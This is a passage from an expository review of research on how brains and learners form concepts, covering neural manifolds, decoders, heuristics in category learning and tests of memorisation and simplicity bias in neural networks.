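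Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets by changing the activity in this area, with their arms almost still. The signals were correlated because neurons share inputs and are connected. The researchers found that a space of about ten dimensions captured most of the shared variation, and they called this space the intrinsic manifold.

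Suppose a monkey controls a cursor with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 always rise and fall together, while neuron 3 varies separately. At first, the monkey moves the cursor up by raising the activity of neurons 1 and 2. If the experimenter changes the rule so that neuron 3 moves the cursor up, the monkey can use activity it already produces. If the new rule requires neuron 1 to fire more than neuron 2, the monkey needs a pattern that its neurons don't normally produce. Sadtler and colleagues made both kinds of change, keeping the new rule within the intrinsic manifold in 42 of the sessions they analysed and moving it outside in 54.

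Each session with a new rule lasted up to 600 trials for one monkey and 400 for the other. The monkeys regained good control when the rule stayed within the manifold, but their performance remained poor when it didn't. When the researchers brought back the original rule, the monkeys were briefly worse at it if they had been using a new rule within the manifold, which suggests that they had learned the new rule. Rules outside the manifold left no after-effect. The researchers had matched the two kinds of rule for how much they disrupted performance at first, how far they were from the original and how much individual neurons would have to change, so none of these factors can explain the result. Steven Chase, one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *Brains Cling to Old Habits When Learning New Tricks* that much of what the neurons can do can be predicted from the dimensionality of this space.

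In 2018 Matthew Golub and colleagues examined how the monkeys had learned the easier rules. Over an hour or two, the set of patterns the neurons produced hardly changed. The monkeys used the old patterns for different movements, even when other patterns would have given them better control.

Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys learned some rules outside the manifold when they practised over several days and the experimenters introduced the change in small steps. The improvement came from patterns of neural activity that the researchers had not seen before training. The 2014 result therefore mainly shows what an animal can learn in a few hours. Aaron Batista, who worked on both studies, told NICHD, the American child-health institute that helped fund the first, that the brain seems to limit how fast people learn new things.

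Oby and colleagues found a firmer limit in 2025, when they studied the order in which patterns occur. As monkeys moved the cursor from one target to another, their neural activity passed through a typical sequence. The researchers changed the display so that the monkeys could see this path, then rewarded them for following it in reverse. The monkeys couldn't do it. These sequences probably arise from how neurons drive one another, which would keep an animal from freely choosing which pattern follows the current one. The result still doesn't rule out that monkeys could learn to reverse the path with months of practice.

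Sadtler and colleagues speculate that similar limits might apply to thought. Combining familiar ideas might need only patterns within the manifold, while a truly new idea might need patterns outside it. But the motor cortex controls muscles, and areas that handle concepts may not have a similar limit. New categories also may not need new patterns. A monkey that learns to group the cheetah with the dobermann could keep the patterns its visual areas already produce and attach a new response to them. How many groupings it could form this way depends on how the existing patterns are arranged.

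### The geometry of abstraction

Researchers study this arrangement with decoders, programs trained to read information, such as an item's colour, from neural activity. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A neuron receiving their signals could do roughly the same, so information that a linear decoder can read is probably easy for the brain to use.

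Suppose a monkey sees a red square, a red triangle, a blue square and a blue triangle. A researcher trains a decoder to tell red from blue using only the squares and then tests it on the triangles. If it succeeds, the activity that separates red from blue must be similar for both shapes. The researcher can also ask whether a decoder trained on all four items can pick out an odd grouping, the red square with the blue triangle. The answers depend on what the neurons respond to:

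| What the neurons respond to | Colour learned from squares, tested on triangles | Odd grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Four neurons, one for each item | Chance | Readable |
| One neuron for red, one for triangles | Correct | Not readable |
| The same two neurons, and a third that fires weakly for red triangles only | Correct | Readable |

If each item has its own neuron, as in a code for associations, a decoder can read any grouping, but training it on squares teaches it nothing about triangles. If each feature has its own neuron, the decoder generalises, but no choice of weights can separate the odd pair from the other two items. The third arrangement lets the decoder generalise and read any grouping, although random variation in firing would make the odd pair harder to separate because that grouping depends on a weak signal.

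A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of groupings available to a linear decoder. If each of n items has a point in a space of d dimensions, and the points have no special alignment, the number is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For twenty household objects in three dimensions, the formula gives 2,320 groupings out of just over a million. In ten dimensions it gives 709,044, about two-thirds of the total, and in nineteen it gives all of them. If a brain compresses what it knows about objects into a few dimensions, a simple readout therefore can't produce most groupings. The brain could still form them, but it would need further processing.

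In 2020 Silvia Bernardi and colleagues used both tests on monkeys. Each time, a monkey saw one of four images, chose whether to hold or release a button, and sometimes got a reward. The correct action and the reward for each image depended on which of two contexts applied. The experimenters switched contexts without any signal, and each switch affected all four images. After a monkey met the new rule for one image, it could often infer the rule for the others. Nothing visible distinguished the contexts, so the monkeys had to group their experiences by what each required them to do.

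Bernardi and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, and from two areas of frontal cortex. They trained a decoder to identify the context from neural activity in some conditions and tested it on others. It succeeded in all three areas, so the neurons encoded context in an abstract form. The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Decoders trained on examples of every condition could also read these splits, on average, well above chance. The monkeys' neurons therefore seem to have had something like the third arrangement in the table, keeping enough detail for many arbitrary groupings while encoding context in a form that extended to new conditions.

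Hristos Courellis and colleagues reported a similar result in people in 2024. They recorded from neurons in 17 patients who already had electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy, while the patients learned responses to images in two hidden contexts. Only neurons in the hippocampus encoded several of the task's variables in an abstract form at the same time. They did so once patients had learned to infer the new responses after the context switched, but not in sessions where patients failed to infer them. The encoding was much the same in patients who learned from spoken instructions as in those who learned by trial and error.

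The patients who made the inference may also have been more attentive, so the arrangement of their neural activity may not have caused their success. Still, both studies distinguish information that a decoder can read from information that generalizes to new cases. Information about context did generalize, and context was also the variable that let monkeys and patients infer the most. A decoder may be able to read an arbitrary split of the same eight conditions from the neurons even if the animal never formed that split as a category.

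### Compression and value

If keeping fewer dimensions helps a learner generalise, learning a simple category should reduce the number of dimensions in the relevant neural activity. Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love tested this in 2020 by scanning people's brains as they learned to sort eight invented insects into categories. The categories came from the 1961 experiments and depended on one, two or all three of the insects' features. The researchers estimated how many independent patterns they needed to describe the activity in each part of the brain. As people learned, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down in the middle of the frontal lobes, could be described with fewer patterns. It took the fewest patterns for the category that depended on one feature and the most for the category that depended on all three.

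People whose attention was more selective, according to a model fitted to their choices, also showed more compression. The result fits which of these categories people find harder. Brain scans measure changes in blood flow, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons, so they can't show how individual neurons produced the compression. Other recordings suggest that the brain can also emphasise what matters without discarding much else. Barrett and Miller cite work in which learning stretched the dimensions that mattered for a task, so that items differing on them became easier to tell apart. The effect was strongest in the lateral prefrontal cortex, where Freedman and colleagues had recorded.

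Reward appears to influence which features the brain keeps when it compresses information. In a study published in 2021, Aurelio Cortese and colleagues showed volunteers cartoon characters that differed in colour, stripe direction and the direction they faced. The volunteers had to learn which fruit each character preferred, and only two of the three features mattered in any block of trials. The researchers compared a learning model that treated every character separately with models that ignored one feature. With practice, the volunteers' choices became more like those of a model that ignored the irrelevant feature. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also responds to the value of rewards, was more closely coupled with the visual cortex when people abstracted in this way.

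The researchers then tried to give a particular colour value by rewarding volunteers whenever activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for that colour, without telling them what produced the reward. Afterwards the volunteers used abstraction more in problems where colour mattered. This is evidence that value helps cause abstraction. It also suggests how a brain could form use-based categories, since a feature can acquire value without distinguishing natural clusters.

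### Fast and slow learning

A brain that keeps only a few valuable features would be poor at remembering that a particular dog had a leaf on its coat. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain deals with this through two complementary learning systems. In their account, the hippocampus quickly stores particular experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, gradually extracts what many experiences have in common.

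The size of the change after each experience explains why one system would struggle to do both. Suppose a learner keeps an estimate e of how likely a dog is to have a leaf on its coat. After each dog it updates the estimate:

new e = old e + r × (x − old e)

The value of x is 1 if the dog has a leaf and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the learning rate. If r is 1, one dog with a leaf raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the learner remembers this dog perfectly but expects a leaf on the next. If r is 0.01, the estimate rises only to 0.01, and the leaf has little effect unless many dogs have one. Nearly every dog has four legs, so the estimate for that feature builds up even at the slow rate.

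Learning quickly can also damage what an artificial network already knows. McClelland and his colleagues trained a network on facts about living things and then taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim and can't fly. When they taught it only about penguins, the new facts damaged what it knew about other animals. When they mixed penguins with the earlier examples, the network learned more slowly but kept its knowledge. They proposed that the hippocampus avoids such damage by giving similar experiences very different patterns of activity, and that it later replays these experiences to the neocortex, mixed with other ones.

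The theory suggests how one brain could memorise the five objects drawn from the hat after a single look and still have concepts that follow structure. The hippocampus would store the arbitrary list, but a slow-learning system wouldn't form a concept from it because nothing in it recurs elsewhere. Some evidence consistent with two systems comes from people with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed such patients dot patterns that were variations on a single original. The patients later classified new patterns about as well as healthy people but were much worse at recognising patterns they had seen. Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 1998 that one system of stored examples could explain both results if the patients' memories were less precise, because classification needs less precision than recognition.

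Later work has also blurred the division between fast and slow learning. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats where to find differently flavoured foods in an arena. Once the rats knew the layout, they could learn a new flavour and its place in a single trial, and they still remembered it after the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. The neocortex can evidently learn quickly when something new fits what the animal already knows. In their human recordings, Courellis and colleagues found abstract codes in the hippocampus, which was supposed to keep experiences apart. Anna Schapiro and colleagues proposed in 2017 that one pathway through the hippocampus stores separate experiences while another learns regularities across them. If so, both kinds of learning may be needed, but they aren't neatly divided between the hippocampus and the neocortex.

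### Categories as predictions about action

The accounts so far mostly assume that the brain receives signals from the senses and then works out what they have in common. Barrett and Miller reject this order. Miller had helped run the cat and dog experiments. In the traditional view, as they describe it, a person who meets a cat on a walk first detects lines and edges. The brain combines these into whiskers and paws, compares the result with a remembered prototype or stored examples, and only then plans to stroke the cat or avoid it.

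Barrett and Miller think the process starts with the plan. Before the signals arrive, the hippocampus and nearby parts of the cortex reassemble past experience into a rough summary of what the body may soon need to do. This summary becomes more detailed as it travels down to the organs and muscles as commands, and out to the sensory areas as predictions of what the person will see, hear and feel. Incoming signals that match a prediction take on its meaning, while those that don't travel back as errors and can change later predictions.

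This process starts with the regulation of the body. Barrett and Miller use the term allostasis for the way the brain prepares for the body's needs before they arise, for example by raising blood pressure before a person stands up. Stroking a cat places different demands on the heart and muscles than running away from one. On this view, the brain uses a different category of cat in each case, and it constructs these categories when they are needed rather than storing them.

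Part of Barrett and Miller's case is anatomical. The sensory areas of the cortex contain many small neurons with relatively few connections. Neurons become fewer, larger and more widely connected towards what they call the limbic edge, where areas connect directly with centres that control the organs. Signals moving towards this edge are compressed because they pass from many neurons to fewer, while signals moving away from it spread from few neurons to many, which allows a summary to expand into detail. The layers of the cortex support this account. Signals travelling away from the limbic edge mostly start in the deep layers of one area and end in the upper layers of the next, and signals travelling towards it do the reverse.

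They also note that roughly 90% of the connections in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, carry feedback rather than new input. Even the relay station between the eyes and the cortex receives more connections from the cortex than from the eyes. Individual neurons also change what they respond to depending on context, so a neuron's spikes have no fixed meaning that later areas could read off.

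The number of connections is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems. In 1998 Murray Sherman and Rainer Guillery distinguished connections that drive a neuron from those that modulate its response. The eyes supply only a small share of the connections in the visual relay station, yet those connections largely determine what its neurons respond to. Barrett and Miller note that others have recently challenged this distinction. But if the distinction is even roughly right, feedback could be far more common than input from the senses and still have less influence on what a person sees.

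The speed of recognition is another difficulty for Barrett and Miller's account. In 2005 Chou Hung, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed monkeys pictures in rapid succession and found that a decoder could identify an object's category from the activity of visual neurons little more than a tenth of a second after the object appeared. DiCarlo and two colleagues argued in 2012 that a largely one-way series of processing steps could account for such fast recognition. Barrett and Miller list these rapid responses among the findings their account still has to accommodate. They could reply that the brain prepares several categories in advance and the picture determines which one it uses. That would explain why monkeys do well when cats and dogs appear in random order, but it would also make the theory harder to test, since almost any quick response could be attributed to this preparation.

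Some psychologists doubt that needs and plans affect perception at all. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed many experiments that had been presented as evidence of such effects, and argued in 2016 that most failed to separate seeing from judging, remembering or paying attention. A hungry person may look for food sooner without seeing it differently. This objection predates Barrett and Miller's article, and it is weaker against the claim that needs influence which categories people use, for which Cortese and colleagues have direct evidence.

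If Barrett and Miller are right, people should rarely form a category that makes no difference to what they do, because the brain would have no plan from which to build it. Every correct answer earned the monkeys juice, so their categories fit this prediction, but they would also fit a theory in which an animal first detects features and then learns what to do about them. Barrett and Miller describe their proposal as open to refinement or rejection, and they complain that studies of the cortex usually stop at the lateral prefrontal cortex and leave out the limbic edge. A more direct test would be to record from limbic areas in trained monkeys that can anticipate the next category, and see whether activity there indicates the category before the picture appears and before prefrontal activity does.

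## Experiments and models on how heuristics build concepts

A learner can only adopt a category that it has considered. Twenty household objects can form just over a million different sets, so nobody considers them all, and heuristics probably do much to determine which few come to mind. Suppose someone has to divide the eight shapes from the 1961 experiments into two equal groups and tries one feature at a time, stopping if a division seems good enough. They try at most three of the 35 possible divisions, one for each feature. They might be able to use the other 32, but they never consider them. A simple heuristic can therefore act as an inductive bias, even in a brain that could form any of the groupings.

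### Starting with one feature

People who sort things without being taught often use a single feature, and it is hard to get them to stop. In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) gave students ten drawings of cartoon animals that varied in head shape, number of legs, markings and tail length. One central animal might have a round head, four legs, stripes and a long tail, and four variants each differed from it in one feature. The other five drawings were its exact opposite and four variants of that. The researchers asked the students to make two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural, and expected them to group each central animal with its variants, but every student sorted by one feature, such as the number of legs.

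If all four features count equally, two animals in the same group share 60% of their features on average under the expected grouping, and two from different groups share 32%. Sorting by one feature, as the students did, gives 55% and 36%. The students' groups were therefore only slightly less coherent, and the students needed to check one feature of each animal instead of four.

Medin and colleagues then tried to prevent one-feature sorting. They added more features, gave every long-tailed animal a different long tail, and told some students to use all the properties. Students still almost never grouped the animals by overall resemblance. But they stopped sorting by a single feature when properties were correlated, especially if they could see how one property might cause another. So people sort by one feature by default, but knowledge can override this. Knowledge also helped with Murphy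 and Allopenna's vehicle categories, which were easier to learn when their features shared a common theme.

A category can also look as if it came from overall resemblance when it didn't. *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989) proposes that people first look for a defining feature and use it to form initial groups, then add each leftover item to the group it resembles more. The finished groups may have no feature that all their members share, even though people began by looking for one.

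When there are right answers to learn, a one-feature rule usually makes some mistakes. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed that people keep the rule and memorise the exceptions. Their model, RULEX, first tries one-feature rules. If a rule works well enough, the model keeps it and stores the items that break it, or just enough of their features to recognise them. If no single feature works well enough, it tries combinations.

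For Type V, the learner needs one rule and two exceptions. For Type VI, a one-feature rule doesn't help, so the learner has to memorise nearly everything. For Type IV, shape, colour and size work equally well as the rule. Which one a learner tries first depends partly on chance, so two people can master Type IV equally well with different rules and different exceptions, and might then disagree about a new item.

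Averaging over many learners hides such differences. *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* compared RULEX with ALCOVE, a network model that stores examples and judges new items by their similarity to them. Both models predicted the average answers to new items extremely well, but neither accounted well for all the patterns of answers that individuals gave. RULEX correctly predicted how common rule-based answers would be. Perhaps some people rely mainly on rules and others on similarity.

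In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 207 people as they learned a Type V category of invented bugs. Among those who saw the bugs in a mixed order, 48% were using only the one-feature rule by the third of five blocks, and 25% were using the rule with its exceptions. In the first block, people classified the exceptions correctly 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if they were applying the rule to bugs that break it.

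The rule was also a useful first step toward learning the exceptions. People in this group who were using the rule learned the exceptions by the next block 30% of the time, compared with 12% for people who weren't using it. Other participants saw the same bugs equally often but in different orders. In the final test, 65% of people who met the exceptions gradually, after learning the rule, used the rule with its exceptions, compared with 44% of those who saw a mixed order and 19% of those for whom the exceptions came early and then became rarer.

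Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small neural network on each person's exact sequence of bugs. The networks showed the same order of success, at 51%, 41% and 29%. They adjusted their connections slightly after each trial, and features that explain more of the answers have more influence on that kind of learning. Nobody had programmed them to try one feature first. A person who seems to follow a one-feature heuristic may therefore not be using a separate procedure, though the researchers adjusted the networks' noise and learning rate to match human accuracy.

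### Leaving out what a task does not need

Trying one feature at a time limits which groupings a learner considers. People can also simplify by leaving parts of a situation out of the mental picture they use to plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a picture a construal. They propose that people choose construals by weighing how well the resulting plan will work against how much they have to keep in mind:

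value of a construal = value of the plan it leads to − number of obstacles it includes

For example, a person must move a dot through a maze to a goal. Each step loses one point, and a plan that gets stuck loses 100. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, obstacle B blocks the obvious way around A, and obstacle C is in a far corner. The best route takes 14 steps. The table shows four of the eight possible construals.

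| Obstacles included | What happens | Value of the plan | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The dot gets stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| A | The dot gets stuck at B | −100 | −101 |
| A and B | The dot reaches the goal | −14 | −16 |
| A, B and C | The dot reaches the goal | −14 | −17 |

The best construal includes A and B but leaves out C. The person needs to think about B even if the best route goes nowhere near it, because otherwise they would plan a route through B.

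In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that the formula includes. Ho and colleagues then designed mazes with important obstacles far from the best route, like B. Afterwards they showed people two possible obstacles and asked which had been in the maze. The formula predicted which obstacles people remembered.

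To test whether people simply remember whatever they look at or pass, other participants saw the same mazes as patterns without planning, or followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. What they remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the formula includes.

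These results help explain how a purpose can create a category. If a planner leaves C out, moving it to a different corner makes no difference to them, so all the mazes that differ only in the position of C are the same to that planner and form a use-based category. This category may last only as long as the task. The experiments didn't test whether people reused their construals in later mazes.

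The formula describes which construal would be best, but Ho and colleagues say it does not explain how people find that construal. Their computer model worked out a plan for every possible construal, of which there are 128 with seven obstacles and more than a billion with thirty. A person who had to compare them all would save no effort by simplifying.

*Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often ignore the effort of building a construal. It suggests that people avoid much of this effort by reusing parts of earlier construals. For example, a child who hears that a password is the key to an email account can use what they know about doors to infer that a similar password won't work, that they shouldn't let anyone steal the real one, and that they can let a friend in by sharing it. The proposal is a theoretical sketch, but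 other researchers have tested reuse directly.

### Reusing earlier concepts

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, asked people to work out how "magic eggs" change the length of sticks. Each egg had some stripes and some spots. When an egg touched a stick, the stick's new length was

(stripes × old length) − spots

Bootstrapping here means storing a concept that has worked and using it as a single part of a more complex one. Counting rules shows the benefit. Suppose a learner builds rules from seven basic pieces (stripes, spots, old length and the numbers 0 to 3) and three operations (addition, subtraction and multiplication).

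1. The learner first sees eggs that have no spots. An egg with two stripes turns a stick of three segments into six, one with three stripes turns three into nine, and one with a single stripe leaves two as two. There are 7 rules with no operation and 7 × 3 × 7 = 147 with one. "Stripes × old length" is among these 154 and fits all three cases.

2. The learner stores "stripes × old length" as an eighth basic piece.

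3. Next come eggs with spots. An egg with three stripes and one spot turns two segments into five, although the stored piece predicts six. An egg with two stripes and three spots leaves a stick of three unchanged, and the stored piece again predicts six. The stick falls short by one segment in the first case and by three in the second, which are the numbers of spots.

4. With eight pieces, there are 8 rules with no operation and 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 with one. The full rule is now one of these 200, because it only subtracts spots from the stored piece.

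This learner considers at most 354 rules in the two searches. A learner without the stored piece needs two operations to express the full rule. Since 6,174 rules have that length, it might have to consider 6,328 in all. Both learners could express the same rules from the beginning, but reusing the stored piece makes the full rule much easier to find. This reuse is a working example of the chunking that Ruthenis proposed.

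Zhao and colleagues tested whether people do this by changing the order of the examples. Some people saw three eggs with only stripes, made a guess, and then saw three eggs with both stripes and spots. Others saw the same two sets in the opposite order. Everyone could see all six examples by the end, yet 38% of people who started with the stripes-only eggs stated the full rule, compared with 6% of those who started with the eggs that had both features. Of the people who worked out from the stripes-only eggs that one feature multiplies the length, 79% later found the full rule.

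Seeing the complicated eggs first led people to complicated theories. In that group, 89% gave an elaborate first guess, such as that the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than dots and grows if there are fewer. When these people later saw the simple eggs, half kept their theory or made it more elaborate.

Another version of the experiment tested whether people prefer the rule that contains their stored piece. People again started with striped eggs, but every egg in the next set had exactly one stripe, so the examples fitted "(stripes × old length) − spots" and "stripes × (old length − spots)" equally well. Both rules are also equally long. About a quarter of people stated the first rule, which contains "stripes × old length", and only one person stated the second.

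Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of these two sets, which should have led people to store "old length − spots" and prefer the other rule. Fewer people stated the original rule (9%, compared with 25% in the usual order), but only five switched to the alternative. People therefore seem to have a separate preference for working out parts and then adding or subtracting them, and what they store doesn't fully override it.

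Zhao and colleagues compared these answers with several computer models. One built rules from the same basic pieces but could not store new ones, and it did not reproduce the effect of order. The best model stored and reused parts, and sometimes went back over the examples in a different order, as people were free to do. However, it does not model forgetting and cannot produce the "if" rules that many people wrote down. Engineers have also built program-writing systems with libraries of reusable parts, but the researchers wanted to explain people's mistakes as well as their successes.

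### Changing a theory a little at a time

Someone who has a theory can look for a better one by making a small random change to it, keeping the change if it helps and usually dropping it if it doesn't. *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* (Bramley, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares this process to natural selection. A large random change to a theory that mostly works would nearly always make it worse, just as a large random mutation usually harms an animal.

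Suppose a learner thinks an egg's effect is "(stripes × old length) + spots", and only the plus sign is wrong. With the seven pieces and three operations from before, there are just 22 ways to replace one part of this rule, and one of them gives the correct rule.

Many computer models make bigger changes than this. They treat a rule as a tree, with the last operation at the top, and change it by deleting a random part along with everything below it. To replace the plus sign, such a model has to delete the whole rule and find "stripes × old length" again. In 2022 Jan-Philipp Fränken, Nikos Theodoropoulos and Neil Bramley studied how people revised their guesses about a rule for geometric shapes. People often changed an upper part of a rule and kept what was below it. A model that edits one part at a time described their revisions better than one that deletes and regrows whole branches.

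A learner who accepts only improvements can get stuck if the right theory is two changes away and each change alone makes the theory worse. The methods that Bramley and colleagues discuss avoid this by sometimes accepting a worse theory. In the standard version, a learner always accepts a change that makes the theory more probable. If the change makes it ten times less probable, the learner accepts it one time in ten. With enough time, such a learner can reach any theory, but a person who makes only a few changes will stay close to the theory they started with.

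So two people with the same evidence and the same way of learning can end up with different concepts because they started with different ideas. Such a concept still supports predictions, so it isn't strictly arbitrary. But a person may hold it instead of an equally good alternative only because of the order in which they had their ideas.

The direct evidence for local search comes from small laboratory puzzles. Bramley and colleagues extend the idea to a person's whole view of the world, arguing that nobody could rebuild all their beliefs at once. That seems plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Bramley and colleagues also warn that storing the wrong concept early makes the right one harder to find, as it did for the people who started with the complicated eggs.

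### Whether ignoring information helps

All these procedures ignore information, and psychologists disagree about whether that is only a drawback people accept to save effort. In 1996 Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described a heuristic called take-the-best. Someone who has to guess which of two cities is larger first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether each is a national capital. If only one city is, they choose it. Otherwise, they check the next most reliable clue, and they continue until a clue distinguishes the cities, ignoring the rest.

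In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real datasets, on subjects from house prices to the fertility of fish. They compared it with multiple regression, which gives every clue a weight and adds them up. Regression did better on the data used to set up both methods, with 77% correct against 75%. But on new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, even though take-the-best checked only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7.

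Ignoring a clue can help because estimates from a few cases are unreliable. Apart from noise that nobody could predict, a learner's expected squared error is

bias² + variance

Bias is how far the learner's average estimate is from the truth, and variance is how much the estimates vary from sample to sample. Suppose floppy-eared dogs are, on average, one kilogram heavier than other dogs. A learner who weighs n dogs can estimate the difference without bias, but the variance of the estimate is 16/n. A learner who ignores ears treats the difference as zero, so the bias is 1 and the variance is 0. Ignoring ears is therefore better for anyone who has weighed fewer than 16 dogs.

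The learner could also compromise by using a fraction k of the estimate, which gives an error of (1 − k)² + k² × 16/n.

| Dogs weighed | Error using the full estimate | Error ignoring ears | Lowest error from using a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 (one-fifth) |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (half) |
| 64 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 (four-fifths) |

In Bayesian models, a learner starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about what is likely, and revises it as evidence comes in. The stronger the prior, the less the evidence changes it. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that the take-the-best heuristic gives the same answers as a Bayesian model with an infinitely strong prior, which leads the learner to ignore how the clues are correlated with one another. Ordinary regression is at the opposite end of the scale, where the prior has no strength. In all their simulations, a prior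 of intermediate strength did better than either extreme.

They concluded that heuristics succeed because their biases roughly fit the environment, and that ignoring information has no advantage in itself. This agrees with the no-free-lunch theorems. But Parpart and colleagues deliberately set aside the limits on what a mind can compute. A learner choosing the best fraction in the dog example needs some idea of how large the difference is, and has to do more arithmetic than one who ignores ears. A brain could reasonably settle for the heuristic if the loss is small.

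This disagreement affects how people define heuristics. A heuristic is commonly defined as a procedure that does not guarantee a correct answer. Chow (2011), in *Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that real situations rarely offer a procedure that guarantees one. Chow instead defines heuristics as procedures that aim for a good enough result, need few mental resources and exploit the way information is organised. In Chow's account, that organisation comes mostly from the concepts a person already has. The egg experiments fit this account well, since people's earlier concepts made later ones easier or harder to find.

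In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths generalized the idea of saving effort into what they called resource-rational analysis. They propose that researchers work out the best use a mind could make of its limited time and computing power, and compare people with that instead of with an ideal reasoner. The maze study is an example, because its formula subtracts a penalty for thinking about obstacles from the value of the plan.

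A researcher who is free to choose how much mental effort a model assumes could make almost any behaviour look optimal. The maze study is less open to this criticism because Ho and colleagues registered their main predictions in advance and assumed the same effort for every obstacle. A harder problem is explaining how anyone would come to have the best procedure. In 2020 Patricia Rich, Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that finding a good set of heuristics can itself require an impossible amount of computation. The same limit would apply to a search by evolution. People may therefore have heuristics that work fairly well without being the best their brains could use.

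### Useful concepts that are wrong

A heuristic can also stop people from discovering that a category is wrong. Suppose a game presents equal numbers of blue square, blue round, red square and red round packages. Opening a blue square package loses a point, opening any other gains one, and leaving a package closed does nothing. A player loses a point on a blue square package, decides that blue packages are bad, and opens only red ones from then on. Every package they open now gains a point, so they average half a point per package, while someone who knew the real rule would average three-quarters. But they never find out that blue round packages are safe, because they never open one.

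Rich and Gureckis (2018) call this a learning trap in *The limits of learning*. It depends on the player both attending to only one feature and avoiding whatever seems bad. Each habit is sensible alone, and attending to one feature often makes learning faster. In their experiments, people who saw only the results of their own choices mostly ended up using one feature when two mattered. People who also saw the results of the options they didn't choose tended to use both. Participants still fell into the trap when the researchers made changes that should have helped them avoid it.

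Liquin and Gopnik report in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (2022) that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in this kind of task and learned the true structure better. Exploring can lose points, so avoiding blue packages may not be a mistake for an adult who only wants a good score. The adult's category is useful as a use-based category, but the adult makes a mistake when they treat it as structure-based and conclude that blue packages are all alike.

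People may often make that mistake. In 2014 Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon proposed that people rely on an inherence heuristic when they explain why things are as they are. Someone who wonders why Americans drink orange juice at breakfast will first think of facts about orange juice, such as its sharp taste, because those come to mind most easily. They may settle for the explanation that the taste helps people wake up. They are less likely to think of history, although fruit growers' advertising in the early twentieth century did much to create the habit.

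Cimpian and Salomon think that this heuristic contributes to essentialism, the belief that the members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. In separate studies, they found that adults who relied more on the heuristic also held more essentialist beliefs, after allowing for differences in education and intelligence. Changing how much people relied on it also changed those beliefs, which is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation.

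The heuristic often leads to a true explanation. Dogs bark largely because of how they are built, so someone who expects the next dog to bark will usually be right. The same heuristic suggests that girls wear pink because the colour is somehow delicate, and this explanation can feel just as satisfying. A person who accepts it mistakes a convention for a fact about girls, and may go on to expect other differences that don't exist.

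## Tests of what concepts neural networks learn from training

A neural network can also learn a category that works for its training examples but fails on others. Researchers can trace how this happens more closely than in people, because they choose all of the network's training data and can record or change any of its units.

### Random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether image networks could learn categories with no structure. They took 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and lorries, and gave each photograph one of the ten labels at random. Standard networks learned every label. They needed more training than with the true labels, but not many times more.

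The networks trained on random labels memorised 50,000 associations between photographs and labels but formed no abstraction, because random labels give no correct answer for a new photograph. They were like a person who has memorised five objects drawn from a hat. When trained on the true labels, the same kind of network classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly. The architecture can therefore hold arbitrary categories, so something else must explain why training on real categories usually produces one that extends to new cases.

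Devansh Arpit and colleagues found part of the explanation later that year. When they randomised only some of the labels, a network's accuracy on new images rose and then fell, because it learned patterns many images shared before it memorised the wrong labels.

Language models can memorise too. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained GPT-type models on random strings and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per adjustable parameter. Zhang's random labels contain about 166,000 bits. If image networks store information at a similar rate, fewer than 50,000 parameters would be enough to memorise those labels, and Zhang's networks had over a million. Models trained on real text memorised much of their training set when they had room for all of it, and relied more on general patterns once it exceeded their capacity.

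### A preference for simple functions

Networks are also biased toward some categories before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this bias in networks that take seven binary inputs and return a single 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so it sorts 128 items into two categories and can be written as a string of 128 binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

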